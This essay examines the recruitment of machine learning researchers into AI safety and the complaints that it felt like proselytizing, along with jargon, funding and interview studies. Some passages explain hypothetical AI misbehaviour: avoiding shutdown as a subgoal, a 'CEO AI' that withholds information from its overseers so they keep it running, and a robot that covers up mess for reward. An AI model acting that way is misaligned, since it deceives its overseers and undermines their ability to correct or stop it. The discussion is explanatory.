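# Moral Pressure and Perceived Proselytizing in Recruiting Machine Learning Researchers to AI Safety

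## Who recruits whom, and the four complaints

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data, and it produced most of today's well-known AI systems. Since about 2021, people who fear that such systems could one day cause a catastrophe have been trying to persuade machine learning students, academics and engineers to help prevent one. Many of those they approached were curious. Others complained that the recruiting felt like religious conversion, that recruiters used insider jargon, that they had too much money to spend, or that they implied the listener's own research was morally wrong. Some recruiters think the complaints are fair, and much of the argument has been among recruiters.

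### The researchers

A career in machine learning research usually begins with a doctorate and advances by publication. The papers that count most appear at a few large, peer-reviewed yearly conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) described between 100 and 200 conversations he had as a master's and doctoral student in Tübingen. Most of the people he spoke to were doctoral students, and they knew that moving into AI safety could mean fewer publications and less respect from colleagues. Even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did.

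Many researchers leave universities for company laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which can afford to train the largest models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many of his colleagues feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models.

Recruiters call much of what these people do capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able, as distinct from work that makes them safer. Many researchers dispute that the line is clear, and so do some of the people most worried about AI. One critic of the laboratories argues, in the forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into more useful products. (AGI is artificial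 general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks.)

### The advocates

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems. The recruiters mostly have in mind harm from very capable future systems, up to and including existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On the simplest account, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this account doesn't fit well with how people in the field think and talk about it. Hobbhahn encountered the same mismatch when talking to academics, who often assumed that he wanted to discuss fairness, self-driving cars or medical software.

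Effective altruism and the rationalist community supplied much of AI safety's early money, people and ideas. Effective altruism (EA) tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Hazem Hassan, who runs the EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, explains it to newcomers by comparing the cost of training one guide dog, about $40,000 in 2013, with the cost of an operation to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, which was under $20 (*Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, 34th Street Magazine, 2026). Many effective altruists later applied the same reasoning to people not yet born, and came to see extinction by AI as a higher priority than poverty. The rationalist community is the network around the forum LessWrong, where much early writing on AI risk appeared and where many safety researchers still post results before, or instead of, sending them to a conference.

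Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They add that this community fuses moral convictions with factual claims, which helps explain why an outsider who expected a technical argument can feel that someone has made a moral demand.

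Effective altruists often say that AI safety lacks talent more than money, which makes it easy to conclude that persuading two other people to do the work does more good than doing it yourself. Hassan gives this reason for running a club: "you're gonna be multiplying your impact." Organizers call the wider effort field-building, which means organized work to increase the number and skill of people in a field.

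The AI safety and machine learning communities overlap. Hobbhahn was a machine learning doctoral student, and worry about AI safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Someone who feels lectured about capabilities work may be hearing the criticism from a colleague.

### Where they meet

Much of the contact is outreach, started by advocates with researchers who had not sought it, and it takes a handful of forms.

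- **Conversation.** Hobbhahn and Nikos Bosse put up a poster reading "AI safety introduction—questions welcome" at a meeting of roughly 150 European doctoral students and talked to whoever stopped.
- **Talk.** Hobbhahn also gave an introductory lecture on AI safety to his own laboratory.
- **Reading group.** At Stanford, according to Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, students got free books and spent hours on recent papers.
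- **Retreat.** Tiku also describes the Global Challenges Project, which runs three-day workshops on existential risk for students and pays their expenses.
- **Prize.** The Center for AI Safety, on its *Field Building* page, offers $250,000 in all for new tests that help to assess and reduce AI risks.
- **Stipend.** Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of this recruiting (since late 2025 it has called itself Coefficient Giving), offered some student leaders as much as $80,000 a year.

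Recruiters have focused on some groups more than others. When Gabriel Mukobi announced Stanford's AI alignment group in 2022, he wrote that it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Hobbhahn's experience suggests a reason, since he found that bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, while postdocs and professors were the quickest to dismiss him. He had talked to only a handful of professors, though, and some of them were intrigued. He thought professors had the most invested in their current topics and had seen earlier waves of AI enthusiasm die.

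### Conversion, jargon, money, blame

People who dislike the recruiting tend to combine several distinct objections, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The complaint about conversion concerns the manner of recruiting. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told Transformer that most academics used to regard alignment with the wariness you would feel toward anyone "trying to recruit you to their religion." She was describing a general attitude rather than a particular encounter. Crystal Lin saw recruiting more directly as co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto. She told 34th Street Magazine that the mentors the Center for Effective Altruism found for her were "proselytize-y", and that it was hard to introduce the ideas without also claiming that students ought to choose careers to match. She still found the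 ideas interesting, but quit because of "how instrumental I felt", which someone fully convinced that AI risk is real could also feel.

The complaint about language often comes from people who already take AI risk seriously. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with people in the field, two interviewees said that terms such as "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster) and "HPMOR" (a Harry Potter fan fiction by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky) put newcomers off and give "culty vibes". Everyone in the sample was at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk, so these two were not using the jargon as an excuse to reject that conclusion. Format can matter as much as wording. Hobbhahn noticed that doctoral students and postdocs tended to shrug off a blog post but would take a paper seriously, even one that had not been peer reviewed.

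A researcher troubled by the money may not object to the recruiters' tone or vocabulary. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the funding in a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained model is doing internally: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They worry that if one group of donors pays for the training courses, the fellowships and the first jobs, a topic can grow popular because it has money behind it, however courteous the recruiters are. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, gave Tiku the funder's view that these risks were neglected partly because others thought them speculative, much as people thought about pandemics before the coronavirus. The forum analysis *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, so the picture of a single donor is out of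 date.

Another complaint is about moral-culpability framing, the claim, stated or implied, that a researcher is at fault for the risk that capabilities work creates. The critic who thinks safety research at the big laboratories does net harm says something close to this about people who took their jobs in order to help. The critic's post describes working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic as harmful "on expectation", that is, averaged over the possible outcomes. This is strictly a claim about consequences, but an employee could hardly miss what it implies about the job. Often no accusation is needed, because people building AI who are told that progress in AI may kill everyone can easily infer that they are at fault. An engineer might object to this even from a friendly, plain-spoken and unpaid speaker, either because the danger seems far-fetched or because someone else would do the same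 work if the engineer stopped. Conversely, a pushy recruiter who sounds like a pamphlet may blame nobody.

Disagreeing with the arguments for AI safety is separate from all four complaints, since a researcher can think the arguments are bad and still think the people making them behave well. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, told Tiku that AI taking over the world's computers was "not happening", but he also thought there should be room to discuss AI safety. It can be hard to tell from outside whether researchers object to the arguments or to the way people make them, because it is easier to say that someone sounds like a missionary than to say which premise seems false.

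### Why "perceived"

Proselytizing means trying to convert someone to a belief. Critics use the word to describe how recruitment felt to them, but the recruiter may have meant only to inform.

Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University, is a good example. Bowman (2021) introduced a position paper on AI risk by explaining that, judging from a few discussions at conferences, a large majority of active researchers in his field did not know the arguments at all. On a page at NYU he later called the technology's possible downside "potentially catastrophic" and encouraged colleagues to take such concerns into account. In February 2023 he spoke at a Princeton event called *AI Safety*, and Princeton's notice gave his title as "What's the deal with AI safety? Motivation and ways to get involved." Listeners probably differ in whether they mainly hear such a title as an offer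 of information or as an invitation to get involved.

Hobbhahn came to think that the speaker's approach mattered too. He began by trying to convince people, but found that this made him worse at taking criticism because he was treating his belief as settled. He switched to explaining why some people believe AI safety matters. The content hardly changed, but he thought it felt very different to the hearer, because being actively persuaded of an unfamiliar problem can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses or like being sold a fake Gucci bag. This is a recruiter's guess at how others felt, and he quotes no academic who told him so, but it carries some weight because he is criticizing his own earlier practice.

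Researchers can also fail to notice persuasion. Hobbhahn found it easier not to raise extinction unless somebody asked. In a forum discussion of which readings to give researchers, one commenter suggested starting with uncontroversial material so that readers might be more open to the extinction argument months later. Another replied in alarm that advocates should choose arguments because they are true, not because they are convincing, and the first answered that he had never proposed saying anything untrue. A researcher approached this gently might not notice any pressure.

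Some people who were persuaded also use the language of conversion. Samuel Ratnam, who now does alignment research, attended a fellowship in high school and later returned as a facilitator. He told 34th Street Magazine that the fellowship's worksheets feel like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology".

### Kinds of evidence

Most of what is known about these encounters comes from first-person accounts, which are the best evidence of how a contact felt but poor evidence of how common that feeling is. *My trip to NeurIPS 2025* counts perhaps half a dozen safety posters, about 0.1% of the total. In *Reflection*, jeybird248, an undergraduate at the same conference, felt that people lost interest on learning that the student worked on AI safety. Yet *You should go to ML conferences* calls parts of the subject "completely mainstream" and counts about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML as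 relevant to it. All three accounts may be accurate, but the writers had different ideas of what counts as safety. Recruiters' accounts have a further weakness, because people who felt cornered may have been too polite to say so.

Journalists can establish details that memoirs leave vague, such as what an email said or what a fellowship paid. Tiku quotes Mukobi's message to Stanford mailing lists, which contrasted a world without disease or poverty with "human extinction" and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction. But reporters look for telling cases, which are seldom ordinary. Their outlets can also have interests. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, though it still published a long criticism of the field's insularity.

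In *Big Picture AI Safety*, eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular. The interviewer warns that the other nine did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview, and that nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and much-criticized AI-risk organization, was available. All the interviewees were insiders, so the interviews can show criticism from within the movement but not what the researchers it approached thought.

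None of these sources reliably measures how common the complaints are. The closest is *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), a survey by Vael Gates and a co-author. They asked 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to read or watch introductions to AI safety and to rate, on seven-point scales, how much they liked each one, agreed with it and learned from it. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, and in written comments some disliked philosophical argument and an emphasis on fear. As readers of the post pointed out, a piece could score well by barely mentioning the controversial claim, so the ratings do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Gates, whose own talk was among the materials, called the study a pilot. It also tested written and recorded materials, not in-person recruiting. Neither Gates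 nor the *Big Picture* interviewer asked a representative sample of approached researchers whether they had felt preached at, bought or blamed.

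## An outside movement and its vocabulary, up to 2020

Worry about losing control of machines has roots in computer science. In *Facing AI extinction*, a New Scientist comment piece, Krueger (2023) recalled that Alan Turing had cautioned people to expect "machines to take control". But the movement that later recruited machine learning researchers grew up outside their departments. By the time it approached them, it had its own institutes and forum, and a vocabulary they didn't share.

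### From an independent institute to Berkeley

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, and the publication *Transformer* traces modern alignment research, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, to his work. Yudkowsky held no university post and wrote mostly online, publishing on LessWrong from 2009. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published related ideas in academic venues. In a 2003 paper he popularized the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a powerful machine with one trivial goal. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that AI could become vastly more intelligent than people and, if it did, would probably wipe them out.

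The book sold well and journalists simplified it. According to David Krueger, the result annoyed virtually every AI researcher, and many dismissed the argument as "philosophy". A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Why don’t most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong* made a more useful complaint, that the book was frustrating because it makes barely any claims and mostly draws distinctions that no evidence could overturn. The reader thought academics engage most with writing that makes very few claims and backs them with overwhelming evidence, because that gives them something to push against.

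Stuart Russell was an established insider in AI. He co-wrote the main AI textbook, raised the problem on a conference panel in 2013, published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in April 2014, and founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Yet Krueger remembers colleagues dismissing him as a researcher in "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced. Those colleagues worked on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. After years as underdogs, they had seen their method win the main image-recognition contest in 2012, and Krueger suspects they did not want to hear just then that their success might be dangerous.

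### Why academics kept their distance

People who talked seriously about human-level AI also met skepticism because the field had failed to deliver on earlier promises. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the 1970s, and again from the late 1980s, governments and companies lost patience and withdrew funding, in slumps that researchers call AI winters. Researchers came to see talk of human-level AI as a sign that the speaker hadn't learned from these failures.

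Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author described the after-effects in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of forum posts for people worried about AI risk. They compared AGI to nuclear fusion, which also has a long history of overpromising. They wrote that physicists can extrapolate over several orders of magnitude without losing respect, but that AGI was not a respectable topic in machine learning, which made its risks "a tough sell".

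They also described a field that advances by measurement. Someone turns a vague aim into a test with a score, and others compete to raise it. In 2014 nobody could have built such a test for keeping control of a machine smarter than its makers. In early 2023, the philosopher who started the LessWrong discussion heard a version of this objection from people who worked in AI. They couldn't see how Yudkowsky's approach would work in mathematics or code, thought it "not rigorous enough to even disprove yet", and felt that people on LessWrong neither understood nor respected their work. These are second-hand reports of a few conversations, but Hendrycks and his co-author, who were on the advocates' side, had a similar impression. They thought safety researchers were "fairly unlikable" because they had produced few good papers relative to their complaints.

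### Krueger in Montreal

Krueger arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, already worried about extinction. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls expecting that the experts would either have good reasons not to worry, be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or not have thought about it. He found that most had not thought about it, though a few did look forward to AI replacing humanity.

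The subject first came up over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth" and that what came next was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He explained that such an AI would probably have grand ambitions and the technology to turn the planet and its inhabitants into something more useful to it, which he suspects didn't help. Krueger was a fellow student with no stipend or free books to offer and nothing to recruit anyone into. Later recruiters probably met some of the same reaction because of the claim itself, whoever made it.

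After *Superintelligence* came out, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio Canada to play down the fears. He posted the interview to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticizing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the "alarmists", though not entirely. He thought the research priorities published with the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose "to gain wider support", and he wanted "a radical refocusing of research onto these topics". The thread drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Around the same time, Krueger recalls, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent.

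Krueger concludes that the arguments against worrying were poor then and still are. He is hardly a neutral witness. He started the 2023 public statement on extinction risk from AI, and an episode of the podcast For Humanity introduces him as a public advocate with a new nonprofit, Evitable. The only message he quotes at length from the thread is his own. Bengio has since become a prominent advocate himself, but at the time neither man could point to a system that behaved as Krueger feared.

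### Six terms

The movement's vocabulary added to the distance. Interviewees inside the field later called some of its slang cultish, though several of the terms have plain technical meanings despite their odd names. Nobody has asked a sample of machine learning researchers how they react to these terms, so the reactions in the table are inferences, except for "agenda", where Krueger was describing his peers. The term p(doom) spread only after 2020.

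| Term | What insiders mean | What a machine learning researcher may hear | Nearest equivalent in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-risk | Extinction or a comparable, permanent loss | A film plot with an abbreviation | Catastrophic failure |
| p(doom) | One person's probability that AI ends in disaster | An invented number for an undefined event | A forecast of a stated outcome by a stated date |
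| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on | Machines will crave power | Avoiding shutdown as a subgoal of most tasks |
| Paperclip maximizer | An imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips because it has no other goal | A cartoon about a product nobody would build | A misspecified objective |
| Aligned (of a person) | Sharing the movement's priorities | Passing a test of belief | Interested in the problem |
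| Agenda | A long-range plan for solving some part of alignment | Grandiosity | Research directions |

Instrumental convergence is easy to explain in terms that machine learning researchers use. If a system chooses whichever actions best complete its task, then for almost any task it does better to prevent being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money or computing power. The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct, only that the system plans and that its goal leaves out the operator's right to interrupt. The research priorities that Krueger quoted to his laboratory describe avoiding whatever would stop a system from pursuing its task as "a natural subgoal". "Eat the earth" rests on much the same reasoning. Krueger had used both wordings with the same laboratory within a couple of years, and the sober one, at least,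 started a long argument.

The researcher's suspicion seems justified in the case of p(doom). *Varieties of Doom*, an essay by someone who takes the danger seriously, reports that its writer sometimes gave a figure of 12% while feeling that "doom" conflated several concepts. It also rejects the convention that anyone above 10% counts as a "doomer". Two people who both answer 12% may have different events in mind, such as the death of everybody or a permanent loss of control that most people survive. A researcher used to reporting accuracy on a stated test would want to know what counts as a correct answer.

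The phrase "catastrophic failure" is respectable partly because it is weaker than "x-risk". In a paper on self-driving cars it can mean a crash, so a reader can accept it without accepting that humanity might end. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini tries to connect the two kinds of risk. He asks people who already worry about ordinary harms from AI to see what he calls "capital-D-Doom" as another point on the same spectrum, reached by imagining smarter models. He also asks those who fear doom to talk to the public about the lesser risks that people are willing to hear about.

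"Aligned" causes trouble because it is a technical term for an AI system that does what people intend. In the Stanford announcement, Mukobi applied the term to people by writing of "unaligned AI professors", which professors could take as a judgment of their character. "Agenda" is a milder example. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, an interview from his time at Cambridge, Krueger called it "a very grandiose term" and said that people of his seniority in machine learning would say they were pursuing "a few research directions".

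### Speaking the field's language

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was the best-known attempt before 2020 to translate the movement's concerns into machine learning terms. It is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design, and uses a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer. If the designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. Its owner can't check every decision. It should be able to experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and habits it learned in one building might be dangerous in another. The paper turns each of these into a named research problem, such as "reward hacking" for covering up the mess, and suggests experiments. It sets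 aside superintelligence because its authors thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents and tended to make the discussion speculative.

The change in language made AI safety more respectable, and open mockery became rarer. Krueger dates this politer era to 2016 and credits the paper and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference. Bengio moved from dismissing the concern to calling it valid but not pressing.

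The paper drew little interest to the danger that motivated some of its authors. Andrew Ng, another leading figure in deep learning, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger describes telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would reply "That's cool" and name their own topic. If he asked whether they were worried too, they said not really. It felt to him like the courtesy people show a cult member when they want to change the subject. Hendrycks went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and judged about 2% of them related to safety.

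The vocabulary still carried a stigma in 2022, when Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words", although safety was becoming more normal through its association with respectable topics such as reliability and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model). Researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction. The two acknowledged that they were relying mainly on Hendrycks's experience, since nobody had surveyed experts recently. A reader objected that a 2016 survey of AI researchers seemed to show more sympathy. They replied that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or the people in it, and that more than 60% of respondents in that survey had rated the problem, as Russell formulated it, a low concern for the present. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher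 can agree in a survey that an argument identifies a real problem and still dislike hearing a colleague bring it up.

Translation also meant leaving things out. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) updated the 2016 approach with a new roadmap in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had worked on the earlier paper. They divided the subject into withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering systems, and reducing hazards in deployment. In the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and his co-author then presented much the same problems as a way of reducing existential risk. They explained that the paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of that risk. Krueger had suspected similar reasoning behind the Future of Life Institute's document. Scientists normally choose problems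 that stand on their own merits, and a reader who solves one loses nothing by not knowing the motive. But an academic who learns the motive afterwards may wonder what else the paper left out. Advocates had reason to take that risk, since researchers in the survey *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* also preferred technical pieces.

### In defense of jargon

*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, a forum post by someone who had worked at OpenAI, argues that trying to translate alignment concepts into machine learning terms was largely a mistake. ("Ontology" here means the basic set of concepts that a community thinks with.) For years, machine learning researchers specified a system's goal as a reward function, a formula that scores its behavior. That scheme had no place for instructions in ordinary English or for "situational awareness", a model's knowledge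 of what it is and of its circumstances. Language models then made both ideas useful, and the field adopted them. On this account, the alignment terms sounded odd because they named things that machine learning had no name for.

The writer adds that translating was slow, thankless work and sometimes confused the translators. For example, advocates used "goal misgeneralization," which sounds like an ordinary machine learning error, for systems that learn a different goal from the intended one. According to the post, the phrase suggests that the system missed the one correct way to generalize from the training data, but the deeper problem is that "correct" isn't well defined. The writer had spent a whole paper on such translation and now values it much less, and thinks Open Philanthropy was wrong to push for it.

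The same post, however, calls p(doom), "scheming" and "AGI timelines" too vague or confused to think clearly with, and credits mainstream researchers with pushing safety researchers to be more precise. Its evidence is also limited. The field later took up "situational awareness", which shows the concept was worth having, but researchers in 2015 had little to apply it to because they were training systems that couldn't follow a written instruction.

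Krueger disagrees about the purpose of the conversation. In the Cambridge interview he said that he doesn't think anyone can fully solve alignment, so people will have to agree not to build or release some systems. That requires the support of many academics, because the "die hard people" who are already convinced can't do it alone. The field's understanding is therefore more urgent for an agreement than for work on better concepts, which can continue while the field catches up.

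### Why some safety researchers didn't publish

In *Publish or perish*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger described urging safety researchers outside universities and the big companies to submit their work to machine learning conferences. They told him that this was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have valuable expertise, they said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. When he suggested they learn or hire help, they said they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Transformer later printed these reasons in quotation marks, but Krueger had called his dialogue "stylized", so the wording is his summary of a few conversations.

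He concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read. He also suggested, cynically but while denying that he was accusing anyone of bad motives, that not publishing protects researchers' position, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody with more experience turns up to harshly criticize their work. Commenters pointed out that anyone can read a forum post for free while many journals charge, and suggested the simpler explanation that formatting papers and dealing with reviewers is tedious.

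An alignment researcher who had worked full-time on the subject for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it argued that, for some projects, writing a conference paper would at least halve the amount of real research done. The researcher wrote that climate modelers should spend most of their time improving their models, working with other climate modelers in their own jargon, and leave popular explanation to those who enjoy it. Another commenter replied that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little.

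Neighboring specialists often found the jargon unclear, which weakens the comparison with climate modelers. One commenter, who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning, had found academic papers maddening as a student but found research on LessWrong "even more difficult to understand", and had heard the same from others. Another had shown LessWrong articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others wanted more code and mathematics before they could judge the work, and one reaction was "I can't even say it is wrong".

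## One-to-one outreach to researchers, 2021 to 2022

While some safety researchers debated whether to write for outsiders, a few others talked to them directly. They had some reason to expect researchers to listen. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at the leading AI conferences, and a strong majority thought AI safety research should be prioritized. But a respondent can agree with that while thinking of self-driving cars, and it takes a conversation to find out what they think of the claim that people could lose control of a very capable system.

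### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, who also ran the survey of introductory readings, interviewed 97 AI researchers by video call for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, 92 of them were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and outside contacts recommended the other five. The sample was young and mostly academic. Of the 97 researchers, 38 were doctoral students, 57 worked in the United States and 87 were men.

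Gates recruited the researchers by cold email and offered to pay for their time. The email described a study of how active AI researchers see AI and the future of their field, and gave sample questions, such as what attitudes the recipient would like colleagues to have. It didn't mention AI safety, as Gates acknowledged when a reader asked. Leaving out the subject is a normal precaution in survey research, since naming it would have attracted people who already cared about it. A university ethics board oversaw 86 of the interviews. Still, researchers who had agreed to give their opinions would also hear a case for worrying about AI.

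Gates first asked what excited and worried the researcher about AI, then described its recent progress. Neural networks had broken through in image recognition in 2012, and ten years later the language model GPT-3 could write, translate and do a little mathematics. Gates said that with enough money, talent and better hardware, further progress might lead to systems able to replace every current job, including a "CEO AI", and asked whether this would ever happen and, if so, when.

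Two arguments followed. In the first, the owner tells the CEO AI to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn these wishes into a formula that a machine can optimize, so the system may end up pursuing something else. In the second, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail if people shut it down. It needs their approval, which they give based on a one-page memo, so it leaves some information out. This second argument is instrumental convergence, the argument behind "eat the earth", explained through a familiar office situation.

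Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that AI of this kind would arrive one day, though only about a third of those put it within 50 years. Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the first argument valid, and 55 called the second valid. These counts include anyone who ever said so, however, and at least 18 people called the first argument both valid and invalid within the same hour. Whatever they thought of being approached, the doubters objected to the argument's premises, not its tone. They thought that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch them, or that nobody would give a system such an objective. Others said that people have alignment problems too, and that these put some limit on how bad the machine version could be. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI.

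Far fewer wanted to work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered a question about this, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those said they would first need to learn more or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Thirty said no, often because they had other priorities or thought they weren't close enough to the front of the field to matter. These figures overstate interest among all interviewees, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so as not to frustrate them.

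Maheen Shermohammed, who analyzed the transcripts, also warned that one person, who knew what the study was about, had done most of the labeling of what interviewees said, and that nobody had systematically checked the labels. A second labeler would probably find the same broad split on the arguments, but might not find the same differences between subfields, some of which had fewer than ten people in the sample.

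### What a lasting effect means

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 with three yes-or-no questions: whether Gates could publish an anonymized transcript, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on the person's beliefs, and whether it had caused any new action at work. The other 11 had already agreed to publication. Eighty-two people (95%) replied, a high rate for an unpaid follow-up. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

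The four people who did not respond could change the 51% only slightly, to 49% if they had all said no or 53% if they had all said yes. Including the 11 people Gates never asked widens the range to between 43% and 59%.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem, because interviewees weren't asked which way their beliefs had moved. Of those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Shermohammed interprets this to mean that even unconvinced researchers found the discussion interesting, but someone who came away surer that the worriers were wrong could also have truthfully answered yes. Some may have answered yes out of politeness, since the email came from the interviewer, who had been friendly and had paid them. Nobody asked the same question of researchers who hadn't been interviewed, so it is unclear how many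 would have changed their views over those months anyway.

The new actions are harder to dismiss, though nobody reported what they were. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates called it strange that none of the 12 people who took new actions had expressed interest in alignment work during the interview. Of the 13 who had expressed interest, 11 answered the follow-up, and none had taken a new action. With numbers this small, the pattern could be chance, or some people may have expressed interest out of politeness to an enthusiastic interviewer.

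Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for signs that would predict how a conversation would turn out, and mostly failed. Neither a researcher's expected date for human-level AI nor sympathy with the arguments predicted a lasting effect. At the end of some interviews, Gates asked whether the person had changed their mind on anything, and the answer did predict one. Of the 58 who answered, 24 said yes, and nobody who said no later reported a new action. Gates usually skipped the question with people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind. If everyone who didn't answer would have said no, the share who changed their minds would fall from 41% to 25%.

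### Friendliness as a method

Gates published the first 11 interviews in May 2022 as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, with the script and some personal notes for anyone who wanted to do similar outreach. In an early insider criticism of recruiting, Gates worried in the notes that young effective altruists sometimes treat researchers as "a crowd of young, influenceable proto-EAs". In Gates's view, people established in their careers have worked-out views of the world and will change them only through real dialogue, and arguments that persuade an effective altruist will do little for someone with different values.

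Gates also thought the relationship mattered separately from the arguments, as it does in therapy, and credited the project's success partly to seeming friendly, knowing the subject and having the right credentials. Interviewers probably need at least a loose connection to the interviewee's world, for example as a colleague or a student in the same department. It is reasonable to want recruiters to be friendly and knowledgeable, though a suspicious reader could see this advice as a guide to converting people by charm. According to the notes, interviewers should also spend longer listening to each person, which takes much more effort than repeating a pitch.

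One commenter on the transcripts wrote that people in AI safety often assume AI researchers haven't thought about the risk, but that many of the researchers interviewed knew the arguments and had nuanced views on them. Gates replied that this was mostly true of the five chosen for being worth talking to. Most of the randomly chosen researchers hadn't thought much about the world 50 or more years from now, or heard of AI alignment. Both could be right about different people, so the same pitch won't suit every researcher. A professor who read *Superintelligence* years ago and rejected it would find an introductory pitch condescending.

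In early 2023 Gates and several collaborators put 83 of the transcripts online. They announced the site in *AI Risk Discussions* as something people could forward to technical researchers. An interactive guide by Lukas Trötzmüller sets out common responses from the interviews along with possible counterarguments. By then the project was outreach as well as research. Most participants seem not to have minded, since 72 of the 82 who answered the follow-up agreed to publication. Two participants, the computer scientists Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, let Gates use their names.

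### Eight readings

The pilot survey by Gates and Collin Burns addressed the narrower question of what to send a researcher who might be willing to read something. All 28 participants went through the same eight pieces in a set order, as part of a longer paid survey. Some were written for machine learning researchers, and others were favorites among effective altruists. The table gives their approximate rankings on the three scales, where several pieces often tied.

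| Piece | Liked | Agreed with | Found informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, blog posts on how AI changes as it grows | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates, talk on the interviews | 2nd | Tied 2nd | 2nd |
| Samuel Bowman, position paper for language researchers | Tied 3rd | Tied 2nd | 3rd |
| John Schulman, post on common arguments about alignment | Tied 3rd | Tied 2nd | Tied 4th |
| Stuart Russell, short essay from 2014 | Tied 3rd | Tied 2nd | Tied 4th |
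| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | Tied 4th | Not reported | Tied 4th |
| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | Tied 4th | Last, tied | Tied 4th |
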